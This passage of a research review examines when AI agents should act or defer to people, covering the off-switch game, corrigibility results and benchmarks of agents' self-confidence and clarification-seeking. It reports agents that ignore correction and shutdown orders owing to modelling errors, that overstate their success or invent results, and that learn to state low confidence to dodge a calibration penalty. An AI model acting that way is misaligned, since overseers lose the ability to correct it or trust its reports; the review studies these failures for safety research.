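Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, so σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if Δ is positive, which is more likely when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices closely track the action's value. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

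A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the robot would then be less useful. In the paper's calculations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

Later versions of the game relax some of its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot estimates the person's values from that message. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may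 not be enough.

The original game also assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. An email assistant has such a source, because it can search its user's messages.

### When the agent's picture of the user is wrong

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is well founded. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when it is not. The robot in this paper receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It uses the orders to infer what the person wants, which it represents as weights on a list of features.

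If the robot's model is correct, the best policy does at least as well on average as obeying every order, and better if the person sometimes errs. But it can only do better by sometimes disobeying. If the model lacks a feature that matters to the person, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, an assistant might consider the length and time of a meeting but not who attends. If its user orders it to keep an inconvenient meeting with the division director, the assistant may treat the order as a mistake. In the paper's simulations, irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a robot that always obeys.

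Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it checks whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had been the first it received. A sound model should nearly always lead it to obey. If the robot's model doesn't, the robot should keep obeying orders after the trial period. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The simulations treated each round as independent and assumed a particular pattern of human error, so they are weak evidence about long tasks in which one action affects the next.

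The test can also miss errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) During the trial period, the person always chooses the good action, so the agent's predictions appear perfect. When the agent then starts acting alone, it always carries out the bad one. An assistant that confused archiving a message with deleting it could fail in the same way.

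In Carey's main example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in its programming makes the agent value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. The faulty agent is still uncertain about what the person wants, but both possibilities it considers favour the risky action, so it ignores an order to take the safe action and then an order to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does.

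If the programmers instead build in a shutdown command that the agent must follow, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. It fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the command works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because even a correctly programmed agent would then shut down and accomplish nothing. Carey also tries giving the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. That works if avoiding the shutdown command slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

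Carey argues for a small, separately verified module that can override the agent even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. A permission prompt enforced by the code around a language model partly resembles such a module, because it doesn't depend on the model's estimates. But it protects the user only if it covers every way to reach the same result. An agent that must ask before using a delete tool might still be able to delete the file by running a script.

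*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also supports separating safety from the agent's ordinary goals. It concerns corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown, for which Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria in 2015. The paper proves that if an agent simply maximises its expected total reward, no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across the class of problems in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own rewards. It proposes a set of separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task.

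### What theory cannot settle

These results show how particular errors would affect an agent, but not how common or how large those errors are. The overestimate of 38 points came from one model on one kind of task. Researchers have to measure bias and discrimination on tasks that resemble the agent's real work, and separately measure how often the people who answer its questions are wrong.

The derivations also assume that the agent chooses whichever option has the highest expected value by its own estimates. Language models aren't programmed to do this. A model might state a 35% chance of success and act anyway, or state 95% and still ask. If so, correcting its stated confidence would have little effect on when it asks, unless the surrounding code used the corrected number to make the choice. To find out whether a model follows anything like the rule, researchers would have to vary its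 chance of success and the severity of mistakes, and see whether its decisions to act or ask change accordingly.

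## Benchmark tests of whether agents can predict their own success

Software repair is convenient for testing an agent's self-assessment because automated tests show whether each repair works. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change an existing program to fix a fault or add a feature. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and one attempt can take 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks.

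A separate run of the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the program's code but not change or execute anything. During the work, it read the record of the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards it reviewed the finished repair, and in one variant the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

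| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. A developer might plan to accept any repair rated at 70% or more and send the rest to a person. In the ordinary review after the work, 72% of the failed repairs were rated that high, so most of the failures would have been accepted without a person checking them.

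The AUROC values are low, but the estimates are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The results are therefore consistent with the agents having either no ability to tell success from failure or enough to be of some use.

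All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though the later reviewer could see the finished repair. None of the three differences is statistically significant by itself. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of an option defined elsewhere. After reading a tidy repair, it estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

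### Doubt during the work

The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude solved 27% of the tasks, so its final average estimate was too low.

This decline is of little use for spotting attempts that are going wrong, because average confidence on successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates even fell slightly more on its successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on its failures. An assistant that asked for help whenever its estimate dropped below some threshold would mostly be asking because it had been working for a long time.

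Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work. Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT's stayed close to chance.

### Looking for bugs and rescaling the estimates

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task, the agent tried and failed to add a new identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced what happened to the identifier next, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the addition a 25% chance.

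A prompt that lowered every estimate by the same amount would also improve calibration, so the improvement doesn't show that bug-hunting reviewers usually find the real faults. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on working repairs (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Gemini's fell by 5 points on working repairs and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The prompt may have helped those two models tell working repairs from failed ones, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

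Platt scaling lowered GPT's calibration error to 0.01, much further than the bug-hunting prompt did, but left AUROC unchanged. When confidence is almost unrelated to success, the fitted curve is nearly flat and moves almost every estimate close to the overall success rate, here 35%. If the model were given harder tasks and solved only 15% of them, the same curve would still give estimates of around 35%.

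Using a second model as the judge, instead of rescaling the first model's estimates, did not remove the overconfidence in a smaller comparison with 25 tasks. GPT's estimates of the chance of success averaged 74% for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. All four averages were too high. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Before the work began, all three models' predictions of whether an attempt would succeed matched on 87% of the tasks, and these shared predictions were right in only 13% of those cases.

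### From predictions to choices

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested a wider range of older models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, the models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python exercises, after the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at ranking the exercises by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

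In another experiment, ten models attempted 499 longer repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their attempts by chance of success at the end than after the first call. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

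Claude's confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' experiment and fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The model versions and tasks differed. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work for its estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate run read the record. A developer can't assume that the two methods would give the same answer.

In a third experiment, researchers offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. On each one it accepted, the model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose exercises so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that always knew which exercises it could solve would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

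GPT-4.1 accepted too many contracts, barely changed its behaviour after failures, and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose because this caution avoided some of the losses. It had not become better at recognising which exercises it could solve.

This experiment also gives some evidence on whether models choose as the classical rules assume. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold of stated confidence above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were somewhat risk-averse, but most of their bad choices came from overestimating their probability of success.

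The match may be partly due to the format, because the model had to write its probability and then its decision in the same short reply. The prompt also told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about. Since every contract had the same payoffs, the experiment can't show whether a model would be more careful when mistakes carried a larger penalty.

### Search tools and code tools

A calendar assistant spends much of its time searching messages and events, which may affect its confidence differently from running code. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a web-search tool with a code interpreter, which runs short programs and returns the result. The study used three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it. It then compared the versions' average confidence in their answers to questions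 that all three got wrong.

On one set of factual questions, confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after training with search. On a second set, it rose from 86% to 97%. On three sets of mathematics problems, training with a code interpreter lowered confidence from about 97% to between 87% and 89%.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model can mistake related text for evidence. If this is right, an assistant that finds an old email about a meeting might become more confident about cancelling it, even if the email doesn't show whether the meeting should be cancelled.

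The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, since search was paired only with factual questions and the code interpreter only with mathematics. It also covers only one small model. Even with the code interpreter, that model was nearly 90% confident in its wrong answers.

### Newer models

Researchers have since tested several newer models on different tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two much smaller models on command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted the task 32 times. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance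 of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

An error of 13 points is much smaller than those Kaddour and colleagues found, but GLM-5.2 solved about 73% of the easier benchmark, so its average estimate couldn't have been more than 27 points too high. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC for these estimates, but they do give a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, while giving every task the same 73% would have scored about 0.20. The estimates were therefore no more accurate than that single figure, although rescaling might have improved them.

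OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was far more overconfident on a much harder kind of task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the model to list 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 that were unclear, flawed or already solved. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance on the remaining 87 and solved nine (10.3%).

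Its ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, while expecting most attempts to fail. But there were only nine successes, and they weren't all independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The size of the overestimate also partly reflects how the list was made, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those it overrates.

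The strongest evidence of discrimination comes from web research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, on questions that often took dozens of searches. The agent stated its confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal they tested averaged more than 0.60.

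Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how often agents change direction. On one of the benchmarks, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, and more than eight times in the average attempt. Confidence in a line of search is weak evidence about the final answer if the agent later drops that line. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch less often, three models scored between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through.

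For transfer of control, the timing of a confidence estimate matters as much as the score. Li and colleagues recommend restarting an attempt when the agent's final confidence is low, which works for research tasks because searching changes nothing. A calendar assistant that can recognise a bad result only at the end may already have deleted the event and written to the attendees.

| Study | Model and task | Stated chance of success | Actual success | AUROC |
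|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2, easier command-line tasks, before starting | about 86% | 73% | not reported |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2, harder command-line tasks, before starting | about 77% | 62% | not reported |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open mathematics problems, before starting | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, web research, halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.60 at most |
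| Li and colleagues | Five models, web research, at the end | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |

These results don't show that newer models judge themselves better. All of them are still overconfident, and no study in the table tested the early-2026 models on the same tasks with the same prompts. The higher AUROC values may come from the tasks, since an agent that has found no answer matching the question has a clear sign of failure, whereas a faulty repair can look complete.

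A high AUROC can also overstate how much an agent knows about the attempt in progress. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that confidence may be higher on successes because the task is easy, the attempt is nearly over, or the attempt is going well. An AUROC calculated over all steps from all tasks does not separate these reasons. In text games and a simulated shop, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

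The stated confidence of the model itself, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.46 and 0.58 in the same settings. Formatting may explain some of that weakness. In one shopping test, the model wrote its confidence in the required format only 8% of the time, and Hathidara counted a missing number as 50%.

### Recognising a problem and acting on it

An agent could estimate its chances well and still carry on when it should stop. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 by making command-line tasks impossible. In one example, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The correct response is to stop and name the obstacle.

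GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84%) but responded correctly in only 26 (41%). A correct response also required the agent to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason, so the gap isn't purely a failure to act on what it had recognised. In simulated customer service for a shop, which is closer to office work, it responded correctly to between 41% and 42% of the impossible requests in the first round of tests.

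The researchers then searched for prompts and control code that would make the same model stop more reliably. On the command-line tasks used in the search, its score rose from 45% to 94%. The equivalent search for customer service left the score on new impossible requests unchanged at 25% and reduced the share of ordinary requests the agent completed from 59% to 28%.

In the contract experiment, by contrast, the model's stated confidence predicted its choice very well, but the model had to answer yes or no directly after giving its probability. GPT-5.5 had to notice an obstacle in the middle of a task and stop without being asked whether it should, which is closer to the situation of an assistant halfway through reorganising someone's week. A developer could make the two situations more alike by having the surrounding code prompt the model for a probability before each risky tool call and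 apply the threshold itself. The result would then depend on how good the model's probabilities were.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate with all three prompting methods it compared. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action once they have chosen it. It still finds the scores useful for ranking, but recommends recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities.

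### From coding tests to office decisions

Researchers can score a code repair by running its tests, without asking anyone's opinion. Whether an assistant was right to cancel a meeting depends on what its user wanted, and the user may not know until later. Kaddour and colleagues limit their findings to coding and expect overconfidence to look different where success is a matter of judgement. It could be smaller for office requests, because many are easier than a four-file repair, or larger, because a wrongly cancelled meeting produces no error message.

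Most of these tests also have the agent predict its success on a whole task, whereas a transfer-of-control rule requires an estimate of the quality of one decision. An assistant might have a 90% chance of producing an acceptable calendar but only a 50% chance of being right about a particular deletion. A benchmark that records only the final result would not show this difference.

For the models tested, a designer can't obtain decision quality just by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed. With a record of results on similar work, the designer could correct the agent's average estimate, which might be enough to decide whether the agent should handle a type of task at all. Choosing which individual decisions to hand over also requires discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and the best discrimination scores came from estimates made after the work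 was finished. Whether later models do better is still unknown. For example, none of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.1, which Khaitan and colleagues suggest testing next.

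## Training agents to know when to ask for help

### Setting a threshold from past cases

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" should ask which bowl if there are two on the counter, especially if one is metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that tests a model on past cases to determine how far to trust its scores. It doesn't change the model's weights or require its confidence to be accurate.

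Suppose a user tells the calendar assistant to move "the meeting with Sam", and the developers want it to handle at least 85% of such requests correctly. The model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model which option is right and uses the probability the model gives to each letter as that option's score.

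To set the threshold, the developers collect 400 earlier requests and label the right option for each. They record the model's score for that option, sort the scores from highest to lowest, and take the 341st (85% of 401, rounded up). If this score is 0.20, the right option scored at least 0.20 in 341 of the 400 cases, and it should do so at least 85% of the time on new requests of the same kind. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold because a set of 400 cases might be unrepresentative by chance.

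The assistant keeps every option that scores 0.20 or more and acts if exactly one remains. If Tuesday's meeting scores 0.90, no other option can reach 0.20, so the assistant moves that meeting. If Tuesday's meeting scores 0.55 and Thursday's 0.35, it keeps both and asks the user which one to move.

A model with poor scores can still reach the target, but it will ask for help more often. In a kitchen task with an 85% target, the method asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, the method still reached the target but asked in 86% of cases.

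An agent may ask for help often even with the better model. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

KnowNo also does not account for how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause. To make it more careful about important decisions, developers would have to set a separate target for each type of decision, with its own calibration cases.

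### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, so an office could realistically do it. Keeping the calibration cases representative is harder, because next month's requests may involve new tools, projects or colleagues.

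The person must also choose correctly whenever the right option is on the list. The text given to the model must describe the surroundings accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.

Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one calibration case and assign it the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. They then apply the resulting threshold at every step. Developers therefore need complete example tasks that resemble future ones.

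Finally, the method chooses from a finite list of actions. Option E lets the person supply an action missing from the list, but it doesn't help if the list leaves out a consequence of one of its actions. For example, an assistant might list four scripts for tidying a calendar without mentioning that one also deletes other people's events. The model may score that script highly even though no one has considered whether to delete those events.

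Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives the model relevant examples of past reasoning before it scores the options, but the list of options is still short. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas, extends conformal prediction to several dependent steps whose answers don't come from a fixed list. It calibrates on whole sequences, so it still needs examples similar to the tasks it will face.

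*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of cases, such as a month with far more cancellations than usual. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, its method stayed closer to the target than standard conformal prediction did as the mix varied. Handling a new mix of familiar requests is easier than handling a request unlike anything in the calibration set.

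### Rewarding confidence by the eventual outcome

Training could improve the scores themselves. Hathidara used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make higher-reward outputs more likely. At each step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The main calibration reward for each step was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

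This reward favours honest estimates. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.43. The reward also avoids judging each step separately, which would be difficult because many actions can lead to the same result.

In the first experiments, the agent learned from recordings of attempts by the untrained model. The table gives the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence over all steps in new recordings. The fourth column is for the formula that uses only step number and output length. The last column shows how much of the trained signal remains after a statistical adjustment for both.

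| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (a simulated shop) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training improved discrimination in all three environments, but the simple formula did better than the trained agent in two of them. The trained agent's adjusted scores were still higher than the untrained model's, which were between 0.48 and 0.53, so the agent did learn something beyond how long it had been working. The WebShop result is the least certain because it is based on only about 20 successful steps.

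A developer might not need this training if they can see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. A wider spread of probability across fragments means more uncertainty about what comes next. In the untrained model, a measure of this spread had an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, higher than that of the trained agent's stated confidence. However, many companies don't give customers access to these probabilities, and the measure became much less useful after training in TextWorld and WebShop.

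Hathidara then trained the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Every version of the calibration reward reduced expected calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts were more common and longer. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

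The agent's confidence estimates improved less at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while a formula using only the step number stayed at 0.50. Among the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still solved about 20% of tasks, so the better estimates did not come with worse task performance.

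Whether this helps with transfer of control depends on the decision. If a controller used early confidence to decide which half of the tasks to give to a person, the trained agent would succeed at about 35% of the tasks it kept, compared with 36% for the untrained agent. Training therefore did not help with this choice.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara compared attempts at the same task to check whether the agent could tell a failing attempt from a successful one, not just a hard task from an easy one. In ALFWorld, AUROC for this comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. No version of the reward met the standard for improvement Hathidara had set in advance. The estimates are imprecise because at most 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

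Hard tasks are easier to recognise partly because of how the training works. All six attempts at a task begin from the same text. If all six fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence from the first step, and the agent can learn which task descriptions tend to precede failure. If three succeed and three fail, the same text leads to both outcomes, so the best initial estimate of success is 50%. To improve on that estimate, the agent has to notice what has gone wrong in the current attempt, and signs of the problem may not appear until much later.

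A calendar assistant could learn from past results that it often fails to reschedule meetings with 12 people, and leave those meetings to its user from the start. Recognising that it has just misread an attendee's message is harder, but the assistant needs that ability to know when to hand over a task halfway through.

There was some progress on this in TextWorld. On tasks that had both outcomes before and after training, AUROC for comparing attempts rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but showed no clear gain over whole attempts. The trained agent also wrote its confidence in the required format slightly more often, and Hathidara could not establish whether this or better judgement caused the early gain.

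### When better calibration makes the agent worse

Rewarding an agent for stating its confidence accurately can give it an incentive to stop trying. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error in the stated confidence. An answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. The agent can therefore avoid most of the penalty for a poor answer by stating that it is almost certainly wrong.

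For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 43% to 22%, while expected calibration error improved from 0.53 to 0.09 and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.94. A developer who looked only at the confidence measures would have chosen an agent that answered about half as many questions correctly.

Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that any correct answer earned at least 1 and any wrong answer earned at most 0. Accuracy on the same questions was 46%, calibration error was 0.30, and AUROC was 0.70. The improvement carried over to questions outside the training data, where calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

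The results with a code interpreter were weaker. The new reward reduced calibration error on every set of mathematics problems, but the error remained above 0.5 on the two hardest. All the experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion weights and questions with short, known answers. Xuan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for larger models or for planning tasks where success is harder to define.

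### From stating doubt to asking a question

Hathidara and Xuan and colleagues base the reward on the agent's stated chances of success rather than on a decision to hand over control. These estimates could affect who decides only if the surrounding code applied a threshold to them or further training taught the model to act on them.

A single confidence estimate also doesn't show what kind of help the agent needs. Suppose the calendar assistant is only 50% sure it can move a meeting correctly. If it doesn't know which meeting the user means, asking the user would solve the problem. If it knows the meeting but finds the booking system confusing, asking may not help.

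*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* separates these cases with a prompt, without training. At each step, the model rates from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request is, then chooses an action and separately states its confidence in that action. The model is prompted to ask for clarification if the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more.

The test used five models on shopping and household tasks. About half the requests had details removed, such as a product's colour or where to put a mug. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the missing details and continued.

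The paper measures recall, the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that concerned an incomplete request. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Average F1 was about 0.28 higher with the separate rating than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence estimate.

The final F1 scores were still low, averaging 0.46 on shopping tasks and 0.68 on household tasks. Half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked about every request would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67. The method therefore did only about as well as that agent on household tasks, and worse on shopping tasks. F1 doesn't account for how annoying a needless question is or how much harm a missed one does, so it can't show which agent a user would prefer.

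The averages also hide large differences between types of task. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked a question on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked a question on 11% of the incomplete requests, and 27% of its questions were justified.

Although the questions improved, average task success across the study's five benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. The paper suggests that the extra instructions use up reasoning the model needs for the task, and recommends training models to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It cites an experiment by Suri and colleagues in which training raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

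### Counting needless questions as well as missed ones

In many real tasks, the agent can't tell what is missing until it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) poses this problem in 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five essential details that people removed or obscured. In one database task, for example, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops", but "quick" isn't defined. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question is about a missing detail, the colleague provides it. Otherwise, the colleague replies that the question is irrelevant.

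The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines the share of missing details the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five missing details by asking 50 questions scores only about 0.15. The table shows results for three models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with all details supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Relevant questions |
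|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

All three models could do most of the work when they had the details, but they often failed to ask for them. The low scores in the third column are partly due to the design, because an agent had to find every missing detail to pass a task. Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the request.

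Every HiL-Bench task requires the agent to ask questions, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would avoid asking when a request is complete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this by pairing tasks in which the agent should ask with similar ones in which it should act. It also describes earlier evidence that models ask too little, including a benchmark on which agents tended to invent missing inputs for their tools.

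The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. A calendar assistant that waited that long might already have moved several meetings on a wrong assumption.

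More recent models still ask many needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes leave out requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of runs. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

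The agents were much better at following an explicit instruction to check. When the user wanted to review an action first, the agents asked in 78% of runs, compared with 16% when the user told them to act. But asking did not reliably improve the results. Among runs of the same task, those with a question scored higher than those without for four models and lower for five. About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with such an answer scored an average of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

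### Could this training extend to open tasks?

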